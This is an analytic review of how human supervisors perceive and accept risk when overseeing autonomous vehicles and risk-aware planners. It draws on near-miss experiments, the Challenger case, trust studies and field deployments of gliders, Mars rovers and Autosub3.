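A supervisor who feels much safer after one safe return is overreacting. After 50 safe returns from similar missions, though, insisting that the risk is still 5% ignores good evidence. Fifty returns from calm water are weak evidence about the risk in a storm, and wear from those trips may make a part more likely to fail on the next one.

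This calculation uses only the fact that the vehicle survived, but the supervisor often knows more. Suppose a glider with an altimeter dives to 100 m above the charted seabed. The chart's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of either 30 m or 60 m, and the pilot thinks the two are equally likely. The average chance of hitting the bottom is then 2.41% per dive.

The same safe dive can justify very slightly less caution or a good deal more, depending on what the pilot records. If the pilot records only that the glider came back, the estimated risk of the next dive falls to 2.35%. If the pilot also records that the glider cleared the bottom by 10 m, that clearance means the chart was wrong by 90 m. An error that large is about 15 times as likely with the poorer chart, so the estimated risk rises to 4.5%.

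### The Mars rover experiments

A near miss is an event that could have ended in failure but by chance did not, such as a dive that luckily clears the bottom by 10 m. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether people treat near misses as warnings or as successes.

In Dillon and Tinsley's first study, students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different. Since only chance separates a near miss from a failure, participants were partly rewarding luck. Dillon and Tinsley argue that the manager and the organisation therefore lose an opportunity to learn.

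In their second set of studies, people chose a risk for themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen describe one such task in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011), an article for managers. Participants ran a Mars rover and decided each day, after reading a weather report, whether to drive. One report gave a 95% chance of a severe sandstorm, and a storm had a 40% chance of causing catastrophic wheel failure. Half of the participants also read that the rover had come through earlier sandstorms unharmed. Three-quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

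In the second experiment of their 2008 paper, Dillon and Tinsley gave the two groups instructions that differed by only one paragraph, which the near-miss group saw at the end of a screen of failure data. The paper's online companion includes these instructions and a version for students, who entered the rover's operations day by day, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and read beforehand what payoffs they could earn.

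Participants in both groups stated the risk as 40%, according to the 2011 article, so hearing about safe trips does not seem to have lowered their estimate. A lower estimate might have made driving reasonable, and several safe trips gave some reason to doubt the 40%, because a rover that faced that risk in each storm would survive three storms in a row only 22% of the time. Dillon and Tinsley also considered Bayesian updating as an explanation, and concluded that people lowered their perceived risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They speculate that perceived risk comes from associations with past events, while people work out statistical risk by following rules.

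The usual remedy for a misjudged risk is to show the correct figure, but these participants already had it. A supervisor could likewise read "40%" correctly on a risk display, believe it, and still find it easier to accept after a few safe trips. The experiments are weaker evidence about how large the effect would be at work. No participant risked losing a real rover, and the NASA staff who most resembled working supervisors took part in the ratings study, where they judged someone else's decision after the fact.

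Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, supports the basic finding but offers a different explanation, that people neglect the base rate (how often events of this kind end badly) because the details of the particular case are more vivid. In one of four studies, Kirshner prompted some participants to think concretely and others to think abstractly. The concrete group, which was expected to pay more attention to the details, rated a manager more highly after a near miss. Another of the four studies found evidence of base-rate neglect in personal decisions about natural disasters.

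If Kirshner is right, a log of the last few dives could make the problem worse because it contains only details. A display could show a base rate, such as the number of vehicles lost in all comparable missions, next to the log. None of the four studies tested a display like this.

### When a near miss makes people more careful

Near misses can make people bolder or more cautious, depending on how they interpret them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about a household facing a hurricane, a cruise during hurricane season and an oil rig in a storm's path. People who saw the earlier event as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to take precautions.

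The pilot could react either way to the glider's 10 m clearance. If the report reads "dive completed, no contact", the pilot may count the dive as a success. Reporting "planned clearance 100 m, actual clearance 10 m" makes it obvious how close the glider came. The pilot also needs those figures to update the estimate correctly, so there is little reason to prefer the first wording.

*Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* found that even after minor accidents, drivers tended not to change their own behaviour, expecting the automated system to improve instead. The study suggests that this may be why such accidents recur.

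Gambling experiments give more mixed results. *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling* found that people playing many rounds of one game adjusted their bets markedly after wins but did not reliably change them after narrowly avoiding a loss. The paper notes that learning and habituation over many rounds may weaken the effect of any single near miss. Supervisors also make the same kind of decision many times, so a study that uses a one-off scenario may exaggerate how much a near miss changes the risk they accept.

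*On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses* likewise found no overall effect on betting, but people bet more and felt luckier when the result landed just past a losing position than when it stopped just short of one. Passing the losing position seems to have encouraged them, although they came equally close to losing in both cases. In the hurricane scenarios, by contrast, a sense that disaster had almost struck made people more cautious. This may be because householders can leave or buy insurance, while gamblers can do nothing to make the next round safer.

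*Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019) found that near-losses changed how much insurance people bought and sold when the outcome depended on what others would do, but did not change how individuals valued it. In a control room, a supervisor might therefore approve a riskier plan after a near miss because they expect their colleagues to approve it, even though their own view of the danger has not changed. This extrapolates from a market experiment, but if the effect exists, a study that tested supervisors one at a time would miss it.

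### After the damage to Curiosity's wheels

The operators of NASA's Curiosity rover faced a real version of the problem in the 2008 experiments. The rover landed on Mars in August 2012, and images from its 490th Martian day showed that its wheels were wearing out unexpectedly fast, although it had driven only 4.6 km. According to *Rimmed Wheel Performance on the Mars Science Laboratory Scarecrow Rover*, the project set up a team to find the cause and began changing how the rover drove over rocks. Staff classified the terrain and planned drives more carefully, tracked the wheels' condition, and developed software that adapts wheel speed to the ground.

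*Modeling risk perception for mars rover supervisory control* compares how people supervised the rover before and after the discovery. It identifies four aspects of the operation that were sensitive to changes in perceived risk:

- how far the rover drove;
- how often the operators used its autonomous driving mode;
- how much weight they gave to dangerous terrain;
- how they planned the mission as a whole.

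This evidence is unusually direct because it comes from working supervisors who could lose a real vehicle. But it concerns how they responded to bad news. The images gave them good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, so perceived and calculated risk should both have risen, and comparing before and after cannot separate the two. The rover also kept moving onto new ground, which may have changed how people drove it regardless of the images.

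The period before the images is more relevant to whether safe outcomes lead supervisors to accept more risk. The rover completed many drives while its wheels wore faster than anyone expected. An operator who looked only at completed drives would have seen a growing record of success and no sign of the damage, like the pilot who logged only that the glider came back.

### Earlier gains, effort and deadlines

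A supervisor may also accept more risk because of what the mission has already gained or cost. A simple rule shows which of these reasons are good ones. A dive is worth making if

risk of loss × value of what would be lost < value of what the dive would add

If a pilot considers losing the glider as bad as losing 100 days of data, and the next dive would add one day of data, the pilot should accept up to a 1% risk of losing the glider on that dive.

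Under this rule, earlier gains matter only if the pilot could still lose them. If the glider holds 50 days of uncopied recordings, losing it would mean losing 150 days of data, and the acceptable risk falls to 0.67%. If it has already sent the recordings ashore, they should make no difference. People do not always reason this way. Some gamble more freely with recent winnings than with their own savings, which economists call the house-money effect. Under prospect theory, the same result can feel like a gain or a loss depending on what the person expected. *Near-wins and near-losses in gambling* reports a change in betting after wins, which shows that earlier results can affect later risk-taking, but the players were not supervising anything and a bad bet could not destroy what they had already collected.

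Past effort is not part of the rule. A team that has worked for three months to survey a slope has a reason to finish only if the last dives are worth their risk. They may well be, since a complete survey can be worth much more than one with a gap. If the final dive would add five days' worth of data by completing the survey, the pilot can accept a risk of up to 5%, whether the earlier dives took three months or a week.

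Escalation of commitment is the tendency to keep putting resources into a failing project because of what has already been invested. *Construal level theory and escalation of commitment* (2021) links concrete thinking to less escalation, because people who think concretely care more about whether a project is feasible and less about how desirable its goal is. In Kirshner's study, however, people who thought concretely were more forgiving of near misses. Training supervisors to concentrate on details could therefore make them less likely to escalate but more likely to excuse near misses. Neither study involved people supervising vehicles, and the escalation study found that prompting people to think in a certain way may not always work.

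A deadline can be a good reason to accept more risk. Suppose a dive would add three days' worth of data at a 2% risk, but calmer water tomorrow would cut the risk to 0.5%. Early in a campaign, the pilot can postpone the dive without losing anything, so waiting is clearly better. On the last day before a ship collects the glider, waiting would mean giving up the dive, so the pilot should accept the 2% risk. For a similar reason, Bird and colleagues advise that glider pilots can take more risk in the last days of a contest.

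People may also hurry for bad reasons, such as not wanting to be the one who cancels. Aviation specialists call it plan continuation error when a crew continues with a plan that changing conditions have made unwise. No experiment appears to have measured whether supervisors of risk-aware planners make this error as a deadline approaches. Such an experiment would need to hold the value of the remaining dives constant, because otherwise a sensible response to the last day would look like haste.

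### How organisations grow used to warnings

A whole organisation can come to accept a danger that its own rules treat as unacceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings had failed to seal.

NASA managers had known since 1977 that the O-rings performed badly in the cold, according to Motherboard's *how mistakes were made*. Engineers found damaged O-rings after earlier launches. The damage had not been enough to cause a disaster, and managers at NASA and at Thiokol, which made the boosters, classed it as "an acceptable flight risk" instead of redesigning the part. Thiokol engineers objected through official channels before the Challenger launch.

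In Bayesian terms, the managers counted the flights that returned and gave too little weight to the condition of the seals. A safe return with a damaged seal, like the glider's 10 m clearance, should have raised the estimate of the risk. The launch morning was also colder than that of any earlier shuttle flight, so earlier safe returns were a poor guide to the risk of this launch.

The case shows how this drift can happen but not how common it is. Investigators study organisations that had disasters, and rarely those that tolerated similar damage for years without harm. The case also involved managers and engineers responsible for crewed launches that were months apart. A remote supervisor who sees dozens of alerts in a shift would have more opportunities to get used to them, but might also learn faster which ones matter.

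Repeated warnings don't always lose their effect. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Dow and Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha missed South Carolina and struck North Carolina instead, but Dow and Cutter found no evidence that this false alarm made people less willing to evacuate for Fran later that year. The residents were deciding about their own safety, which may have kept them more attentive than a supervisor would be after many amber alerts.

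Tinsley writes that organisations can prevent disasters by learning from near misses but often fail to, sometimes because of poor leadership and sometimes because of more basic psychology. If psychology is part of the cause, telling supervisors to be vigilant probably won't be enough. A rule that someone must review every dive with less than half its planned clearance would work even when the dive felt like a success.

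### How trust changes during an encounter

After a run of safe outcomes, a supervisor may trust the planner more and so spend less time checking its forecasts, without accepting more risk.

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, tracked trust through the stages of a collision-avoidance encounter. Their 26 participants varied in their experience at sea. In each scenario, another vessel approached an autonomous ship from starboard, so the collision regulations would normally require the autonomous ship to give way.

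Trust grew gradually while the ship sailed normally. It fell sharply when the ship chose and carried out a manoeuvre, then partly recovered at the end. Participants trusted the ship more when it followed the regulations and turned at a suitable time, and less when it turned very early or at the last moment. In a statistical model of the results, trust at one stage also appeared to affect trust at the next.

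These participants trusted the ship less after a last-minute turn, even though the result was safe. In the 2008 study, by contrast, participants rated a manager who had a near miss much like one who succeeded. Watching the danger develop may explain the difference, since someone who reads only the outcome can easily overlook how close it was. The seafarers also trusted the ship less after a very early turn, which would usually leave more room, so their trust partly reflected whether the ship behaved as a competent sailor would. Song and colleagues found that ratings of dependability, predictability, human-likeness and faith grouped together, while ratings of safety formed a separate factor.

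The study is relevant to supervisors at sea, but it does not show whether they accept more risk after safe outcomes. It measured how trust rose and fell within short encounters, and participants did not have to choose the highest risk at which they would let a manoeuvre proceed. A supervisor whose trust fell during one encounter might watch the next more closely and still let the ship pass just as close.

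*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) measured trust and perceived risk separately in an experiment on automated driving. Some participants were told beforehand that the risk was low, others were told it was high, and a control group was told neither. Perceived risk was much higher when the car made errors than when it made none. This increase was larger in the control group than among participants told that the risk was high, perhaps because the errors surprised the control group more. An organisation that describes the risk frankly before a campaign might therefore see a smaller rise in perceived risk after the first fault. However, the experiment measured people's ratings of automated cars, and it is untested whether describing the risk this way would also make supervisors' decisions steadier.

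When someone supervises several vehicles, the record of one can also affect trust in the others. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment in which 161 students used the RESCHU simulator to supervise four drones that identified targets. For some students, one drone was right only 70% of the time while the other three were always right. Students who had no information about accuracy trusted all four drones similarly and checked them about equally often. Those who saw each drone's accuracy and received feedback after each answer matched their trust to the drones more closely, but did not perform better. If good results also affect trust in other vehicles, a long run of safe missions by one vehicle could make a supervisor trust a newer one too much.

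### When supervisors have more to lose

In another experiment, Shaw varied how much money people could lose while working with an autonomous system. Each of the 30 participants received $50 and would lose part of it for scoring below a set standard. The amount at stake was $10 in half of the design and $40 in the other half. For seven minutes, each participant used four drones to stop enemies from reaching a no-fly zone. An autonomous teammate guarded a neighbouring area with four other drones, and participants could step in there.

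Participants with $40 at stake intervened more in the teammate's area. They also let fewer enemies through, although their scores were not significantly higher. Shaw concludes that people may rely too little on automation when the stakes are high, and give themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules show when an intervention was worthwhile. Participants earned 50 points if the teammate destroyed a red enemy in its own area but only 30 if they did it themselves, and they lost 30 if the enemy got through. If the teammate's chance of missing is m, leaving it alone earns an average of 50(1 − m) − 30m points. Intervening is better when

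30 > 50 − 80m, or m > 25%

The threshold is the same for the less valuable orange enemies. The calculation assumes that the participant would hit the target and had nothing more useful to do elsewhere. The amount of money at stake does not affect the threshold, so participants who cared only about their expected score should have intervened equally often in both groups.

Shaw used interventions as a measure of low trust, but they could have other causes. Participants with $40 at stake may have thought the teammate just as capable but tried harder, which would fit with fewer enemies getting through. They may also have been less willing to accept a given chance of a miss. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to record what participants did and ask how often they expected the teammate to miss.

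Participants in Loft and colleagues' vehicle-selection task also became more careful when more money was at stake. Neither study varied the outcomes of earlier missions, so neither shows whether a run of successes would cancel this extra caution.

### Changing the bound on purpose

An organisation may have good reasons to accept more risk partway through an operation. If an undersea volcano begins to erupt near a glider, and the next dive would add three days' worth of data instead of one, the acceptable risk in the earlier example rises from 1% to 3%. Ayton and Williams' risk bounding functions build this kind of trade-off into a planner in advance. Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?* describes a method by Wettergreen and Candela at Carnegie Mellon University that weighs the danger of sending a rover somewhere new against the scientific value of what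 it might find there.

Earlier safe dives affect this decision only by improving the estimate of the risk. A supervisor who wants to raise the bound should therefore be able to name a new goal or new evidence about the danger. A record of safe dives counts as such evidence only if someone has worked out how much it should change the estimate.

In a scenario in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), an autonomous ground vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier takes a detour that exceeds its risk threshold. The commander notices, judges that the detour serves the purpose of the mission, and approves it. The commander knows the limit and has the authority to change it, so the approval is not drift.

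However, the vehicle in this fictional mission has already exceeded its threshold when the commander approves. One approval after the fact may be sensible in an emergency. But if every such detour ends well and every commander approves it, the vehicle will in practice have a higher limit that nobody chose. When there is time, asking for approval before the vehicle crosses the threshold would prevent this. When there isn't, supervisors could review the detour afterwards and decide whether to allow similar ones in future.

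Supervisors can also drift toward accepting more risk without exceeding the bound. Suppose a supervisor first approves a plan with a 2% risk, and after each safe mission accepts one that is a tenth riskier than the last. After eight safe missions, the supervisor accepts a 4.3% risk, which is still below a 5% bound.

Approved plans alone may not reveal whether supervisors have begun to accept more risk. The risk in those plans could have risen because worse weather ruled out safer ones, while the supervisors' standards stayed the same. An organisation would also need to record refused plans, along with the forecast risk, the value of the goal and the reason for each decision. It should compare missions in similar surroundings, since participants in the seabed study tolerated less risk where the environment was more complex. If supervisors begin to approve plans they would have refused a month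 earlier, for goals of the same value and with no new evidence about the danger, they have become more willing to accept risk.

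## What happened when crews supervised risk-aware planners in the field?

Few crews have published a record of the plans they refused, the forecast risk at the time and their reasons. Field reports usually describe where a vehicle went, who planned its route and whether it came back. They can show that a crew used a planner in dangerous water, and sometimes who set the limits, but not that a risk figure changed a decision, because no other crew faced the same decision without the figure. Many of the people who wrote these reports also helped build the planner or the risk process they describe, and a team has less reason to write up a trial that went badly.

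### Gliders in a reef and over seeps

In March and April 2015, engineers from MIT and the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution tried a risk-aware planner on an underwater glider at Scott Reef, off western Australia. Normally an engineer turns the scientists' goals into a script of low-level commands, but Coley describes in *A New Age for Underwater Autonomy* how the planner did this instead. It worked out which sites the glider would visit, how close the glider would pass to the reef when the currents were uncertain, and when it would surface to determine its position.

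Brian Williams, the MIT professor who led the planner's development, told Coley that the team adapted the system every day. They first made sure that the glider was reliable, then tested several ways of navigating until one handled risk and energy well. They moved on to replanning and then to the mission planner. They sent the glider into areas that operators normally consider too dangerous for it only after these stages. The crew therefore accepted harder missions as easier ones succeeded. Each stage tested something that the next one needed, which gave the crew a better reason to accept harder missions than a run of luck would have, but the article doesn't mention a risk bound or any figure that the crew saw.

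Murray, Ingham and colleagues (2017), in *2017 Technical Development Progress Update*, call the planner a decision support system. Operators used it to plan observations and paths between surfacings, and it then wrote scripts that the glider could run directly. In September 2016 the team took it to the Santa Barbara Basin, off California, to survey seeps, places where fluids such as oil or gas leak from the seafloor. Currents reached 80% of the glider's speed. The glider came within 15 m of 13 of its 18 goals during their time windows.

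Whether meeting 13 of 18 goals is a good result depends on the planner's forecasts. If it gave each goal an independent 10% chance of being missed, five or more misses would happen only about 3% of the time, and a supervisor would have reason to begin doubting the forecasts. If it gave each goal a 30% chance of being missed, five misses would be ordinary. Murray and colleagues report the result without the forecasts and don't describe what the operators saw. Even accurate forecasts would have covered the risk of missing goals, not the risk of losing gliders.

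### Choosing where to dive

In December 2018, Williams's group and Woods Hole took several planners to the seeps off Costa Rica. One of them, Spock, chose sites for a remotely operated vehicle (ROV) and a glider. According to *Using a Ladder of Seeps With Computer Decision Processes* (2021), people planned the first ROV dives by hand, and Spock helped plan the next five, along with two glider missions. For each dive, Spock selected between 2 and 10 sites from the 10 to 40 within reach. The scientists checked its choices by hand to make sure they were logical and worth visiting.

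Spock's scores combined the chance that a site had a seep with how much a visit would improve later predictions. Spock favoured pockmarks, which are shallow pits in the seafloor, partly because they were so rare in the local data that nobody knew how often they had seeps. A geologist who misread the ranking as an order of likelihood might have rejected a useful site because it seemed unlikely to have a seep. The method calculates the two parts separately, so a display could show both, but neither measures the chance of losing the vehicle.

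MIT News' *Engineers program marine robots to take calculated risks* reported that the planned paths mostly matched those that several geologists on board proposed. The team had based Spock's starting probabilities on expert opinion and a published survey of 112 possible seep sites in the area, so some agreement was expected. Lori Summa, a geologist on the cruise, said that after several dives the software began to choose sites that geologists might not have chosen at first. As in the laboratory, agreement doesn't show whether the people or the planner had judged well, and the geologists may not have looked at a risk figure at all.

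According to the same MIT News article, scientists decided beforehand what ratio of risk to reward would justify a path, and the vehicle went ahead only if the path met it. This follows the idea of a risk bounding function, which permits more risk for more reward. Benjamin Ayton, who helped develop the method, described a glider climbing an unstable underwater slope, where it could not take many risks. The planner found a quick way up that led to no seeps but taught the team more about the area. The article gives the clearest description of who set the limit, but it doesn't report the ratio or whether anyone changed it during the cruise.

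The researchers were "waiting uneasily" for the gliders to make contact, according to a cruise log from the Schmidt Ocean Institute, which ran the ship. A glider sends no position while under water, so the crew had no new data to update a forecast until it surfaced. Also according to the log, the planners took more than a day early in the cruise to produce a simple plan that a person could have sketched in seconds, but by the end they produced detailed plans in seconds. At that speed, a supervisor could compare several plans before a dive.

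People and software sometimes both chose where the vehicle went on a single dive. On 17 December, according to a dive log from the Schmidt Ocean Institute (2018), the vehicle explored sites where sonar had detected bubbles, and the planner added further waypoints along the track. A find on such a dive would be difficult to credit to the people or the planner alone.

The team later used Spock at Kolumbo, an active underwater volcano near Santorini in Greece. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Spock versus the volcano* describes five dives by the robot Nereid Under Ice, most of which Spock planned. Some scientists were uneasy about its choices and preferred sites they already knew. Richard Camilli, the expedition's leader, overruled them: "I had to draw a line in the sand." He later said that the sites had been astounding and that nearly everyone had come to accept the planner.

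This disagreement was about which targets to visit, so it does not show how anyone interpreted a risk figure or whether the scientists thought Spock's sites were more dangerous. Camilli also had a reason to follow Spock that an ordinary supervisor would not have, because he had worked on the project that developed these planners and one aim of the expedition was to find out how far people could hand decisions over to them. The scientists changed their minds after seeing good results, but nobody knows what the robot would have found at the sites they preferred.

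### A loss limit for Antarctica

A much fuller account of a risk limit comes from Autosub3, a British vehicle that explored the water under the floating part of Antarctica's Pine Island Glacier in early 2009. Its engineers, not an onboard planner, calculated the chance of losing it. But someone still had to compare that forecast with a limit and say yes or no, as a supervisor would.

Brito and Griffiths describe three roles in *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3*. The Director of the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton, who was responsible for Autosub3, set an acceptable probability of loss based on the cost of buying, operating and replacing the vehicle. The chief scientist listed the missions and their distances. The engineers then calculated the probability of loss. If that probability exceeded the Director's limit, the team had to reduce the risk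 or drop missions.

The engineers could not simply count past losses, because Autosub3 had never been lost. They had a record of its faults instead, and asked experts how likely each fault would have been to cause a loss under ice. They put the answers into a modified form of the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients survive:

S(r) = (1 − p₁/n₁) × (1 − p₂/n₂) × …

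S(r) is the chance of surviving to distance r, and its formula has one term for each fault that occurred before that distance. In the ordinary method, n is the number of cases still under observation and p is 1 for every death, but here p is the experts' probability of loss. If n is 20, a fault that would certainly sink the vehicle lowers estimated survival by 5%, and one with a 58% chance of sinking it lowers survival by 2.9%.

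The Director set limits for four sets of missions: a minimum set of three missions under the ice shelf, a desired set of six, and a version of each for when sea ice lay in front of the glacier. In the table, the lower calculated risk comes from a group of optimistic experts and the higher from a pessimistic group.

| Missions | Director's limit | Calculated risk at first | Distance to run first where recovery was possible |
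|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum set, no sea ice | 10% | 26–56% | 28 km |
| Minimum set, sea ice | 17% | 40–81% | 33 km |
| Desired set, no sea ice | 20% | 53–86% | 43 km |
| Desired set, sea ice | 23% | 64–96% | 48 km |

The Director accepted more risk in return for more science, but also accepted more risk for the same number of missions when sea ice made them more dangerous. Unless measurements under the sea ice were worth the extra risk, the limits partly rose with the danger instead of restricting how much risk the missions took.

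Every calculated risk was far above its limit, even with the optimists' judgments. The team redesigned a part that had failed and removed its faults from the data. They also planned a test run before each mission under the ice, in water where they could recover the vehicle. This helps because many faults appear early. On the optimists' curve for the ice shelf, the chance of survival falls to about 90% in the first 30 km and to about 88% by 100 km. A vehicle that has survived the first 30 km therefore has a forecast risk of about 2% over the next 70 km (1 − 0.88/0.90), compared with 12% for a vehicle that starts the whole 100 km under the ice.

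*Eliciting Expert Judgment on the Probability of Loss of an AUV* (Brito, Griffiths and Trembranis, 2008) reports that after these changes the calculated risks were 10%, 17%, 20% and 23%, exactly the Director's limits. The team could choose the distance that brought each risk down to its limit, so the match is not evidence that the estimates were accurate. A director who saw only "calculated 10%, acceptable 10%" would not know that the experts' first estimates had been 30 percentage points apart.

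### How far the experts differed

Ten experts from outside the Southampton centre took part, with between 1.5 and 24 years of experience. Eight of them answered a direct question about each of 63 faults, namely how likely the vehicle was to be lost if that fault occurred in a given environment. Their average answers differed enormously:

| Environment | Lowest expert's average | Highest expert's average | Ratio |
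|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.21% | 7.2% | 34 |
| Coastal water | 0.31% | 9.8% | 31 |
| Sea ice | 1.7% | 28% | 17 |
| Ice shelf | 7.1% | 39% | 6 |

These experts had read the same fault descriptions, so the spread reflects their judgment. Differences in general caution don't explain it, because the expert with the highest average under the ice shelf had the second lowest in open water. The groups agreed fairly well about the worst faults. For a loose line that had jammed the propulsion motor, the optimists estimated a 98% chance of loss under an ice shelf and the pessimists 83%. Much of the gap between the groups must therefore come from less serious faults, which were more numerous.

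Even the group names could mislead, because Brito and Griffiths sorted experts by how their answers were spread across the range of probabilities, not by their averages. One of the six pessimists for the ice shelf had an average probability of 7.2%, lower than the 20% average of one of the two optimists.

Brito and colleagues also told the experts that only two autonomous vehicles had ever gone under an ice shelf, and that both had been lost, one on its first such mission and the other on its second. This may have corrected the judgments of experts used to safer water, or it may have made their risk estimates too high, since three missions by two other vehicles are little evidence about Autosub3.

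The team kept the experts apart to avoid groupthink, in which members of a group drift towards a shared view, but this meant nobody could correct a colleague who had misunderstood a fault. In *A Behavioral probabilistic risk assessment framework for managing autonomous underwater vehicle deployments*, Brito, Griffiths and colleagues later brought experts together for an Arctic campaign. The experts agreed on the risks in a workshop, then met again after the expedition to compare predicted and observed risk. The largest error was 9%. Most field reports lack this check, although a single campaign can test only a few of the predictions.

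### After Autosub3 hit the ice

On its fourth mission under Pine Island Glacier, Autosub3 struck the ice 55 km from the edge after its collision avoidance failed. It was damaged but navigated back to open water. Three of the centre's own experts judged that the fault had a 58% chance of causing a loss, and the engineers added this estimate to the model. The method therefore counts a near miss as a partial loss, which guards against the tendency to treat it as a success.

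The mission had also revealed a ridge about 300 m high on the seafloor, and the chief scientist asked for two more missions to study it, each with about 100 km under the ice. The engineers calculated a risk of about 5% for each mission and 9% for both, assuming the vehicle first completed a 48 km run in water where it could be recovered. The Director approved both missions.

The 5% depends on how the distances are counted. Brito and Griffiths fitted a curve in which the chance of surviving r kilometres is:

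S(r) = exp(−(r/3055)^0.5716)

For a vehicle that has survived 48 km, the risk of loss before 100 km is 1 − S(100)/S(48), or 4.7%, which matches the published figure. But this figure covers only the 52 km after the monitored run. If all 100 km under the ice come after the first 48 km, the calculation should be 1 − S(148)/S(48), which gives 8.1% for each mission and about 15% for the two missions together. The missions covered 157 km and 167 km in total, which fits the second calculation better. The Director might have approved this higher risk too, since the ridge was an important find.

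It is also unclear which limit applied. The original limit for the desired missions was 20%, and the completed missions had already used part of it. Brito and Griffiths say that the team considered the new risk acceptable, but not whether anyone subtracted the risk already used from the original limit or set a new one. The Director was responsible for the vehicle and had the authority to do either.

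Autosub3 completed both missions and returned safely, having travelled 510 km under the ice during the campaign. One safe return is weak evidence about whether the risk estimate was accurate. The campaign is better evidence that a crew can reassess risk at sea after bad news and still leave the decision to the person who set the risk limit.

### Four pilots against a planner

Field reports rarely compare people with a planner on the same task. Woithe, Eichhorn and colleagues made this comparison in a simulator in *Assessing Automated and Human Path Planning for the Slocum Glider*. Four pilots, whose experience ranged from a few hours to more than ten years, steered a glider across a bend in the Gulf Stream. The researchers asked them to arrive as quickly as possible while protecting the glider as if it were real.

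The pilots' best times ranged from 3.07 to 3.34 days, and the planner took 2.92 days. A glider that received no help took 3.38 days, so there was little room to do better. The conditions were also unequal, because the planner used the same model of the currents that moved the simulated glider, while the pilots saw only a map of the surface currents. The researchers had adjusted the planner's settings to get its result, but three of the pilots had more than one attempt, and the published times are their best.

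Two of the pilots used the fast current but avoided its strongest parts, because they might not have been able to escape. Another went in deeper and then made a cautious exit near the destination. The planner, which minimised travel time, needed less caution because it had a forecast of the currents. In the real ocean the forecast could be wrong, and a pilot's wider margin might save the glider, even though it would look like a mistake if only travel times were compared.

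Some pilots said they were slightly more aggressive on repeat attempts. Woithe and colleagues attribute this to the pilots growing more comfortable with the software and knowing the glider wasn't real. It resembles the way people may become bolder after safe outcomes, but the pilots had also learned the currents, and no one measured how much risk they were willing to accept.

The experiment also showed that some pilots were right to distrust a piece of standard software, the glider's correction for currents. Several experienced pilots sometimes switched it off because they found it hard to navigate with, although they had not identified the fault. The researchers tested it with a target 35 km away and a current of 50 cm/s flowing straight towards the target. At a typical glider speed of 35 cm/s, the software would calculate a trip of 100,000 seconds, during which the current would carry the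 glider 50 km. It would then move the aim point back by 50 km, to 15 km behind the start. In the simulation, the glider did turn away from its target and head into the current.

### Handing over gliders in the North Sea

Pilots handed over control in stages in the work that Darvariu and colleagues reported in 2026, which included long deployments in the North Sea between May and October 2025. At first, the planner received copies of a real glider's messages and wrote instructions for a "shadow" glider. The instructions had no effect, but pilots could check them. Next, pilots sent the checked instructions to the real glider by hand. The planner then took full control during working hours, when people were around to watch, and pilots steered the glider the rest of the time. By the start of the first long deployment, the pilots were comfortable just monitoring it.

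This is a sensible way to build trust, because pilots could catch bad instructions before they caused harm. It is less useful as evidence about the pilots' judgment, because the paper describes their growing confidence but doesn't count the instructions they rejected. Without that count, readers can't tell pilots who checked carefully from those who had stopped checking.

The pilots also had no probability of loss to interpret. The planner was designed to shorten the trip, and the team controlled the danger with a boundary on the map. Strong tides near a floating wind farm could carry a glider into the turbines or shipping lanes. If a glider surfaced outside the boundary, the software sent it straight back towards the centre. One glider surfaced outside on 20% of its dives and the other on 3%. A supervisor can see at a glance whether a glider is outside the boundary, but the boundary doesn't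 distinguish a glider just outside in calm water from one drifting towards a turbine.

As a further precaution at the wind farm, the operators allowed the gliders only to steer straight for their goals during the first weeks of automatic control, and let the planner choose other headings later. Darvariu and colleagues compared these two methods. In the calmer area, the planner shortened the average crossing from 22.6 km to 20.5 km, a statistically significant difference. At the wind farm, it was faster on one glider and slower on the other, and neither difference was significant. Pilots said the system reduced their work, but the trial didn't compare it with human piloting, so it can't show whether they would have lost fewer gliders or chosen better routes by steering themselves.

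### How rover teams learned from driving

Planetary rover teams have had more time to change their habits than a crew on a two-week cruise. *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (Lamarre and Kelly, 2024) describes how those habits changed, based partly on conversations with the people who operate NASA's Mars rovers. Before a drive, operators set limits on measures such as wheel slip, driving time and motor current, and mark areas that the rover must not enter. Operators can check a slip limit against the rover's data afterwards, which they can't do with a probability of loss.

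After sharp rocks damaged Curiosity's wheels, its planners favoured softer ground, which lowered the risk of wheel damage but raised the risk of slipping. On its 709th Martian day the rover entered a field of large sand ripples called Hidden Valley and slipped much more than it had on earlier ripples. The rover took several days to get back to the entrance, and the planners decided to avoid large ripple fields in future. A display that showed only the risk of wheel damage would have made the sandy route look like a clear improvement.

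When Curiosity reached a new type of ground, the operators sometimes made a short drive to find out how the rover handled on it, accepting a small risk to get a better estimate of a larger one later. The planners of Perseverance, a newer rover, chose to go round a rugged area called Séítah, although the route was twice as long. They expected the rover to drive itself more quickly that way because it had already done well on similar terrain. The earlier successes were relevant evidence because the team had compared the terrain as well as counted the drives.

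These examples describe well how experts reason, but Lamarre and Kelly chose them to argue that future rovers need the same abilities. Cases in which operators learned the wrong lesson would not have supported that argument. Unlike a supervisor watching a ship or a car, the operators also had days to study images before a drive.

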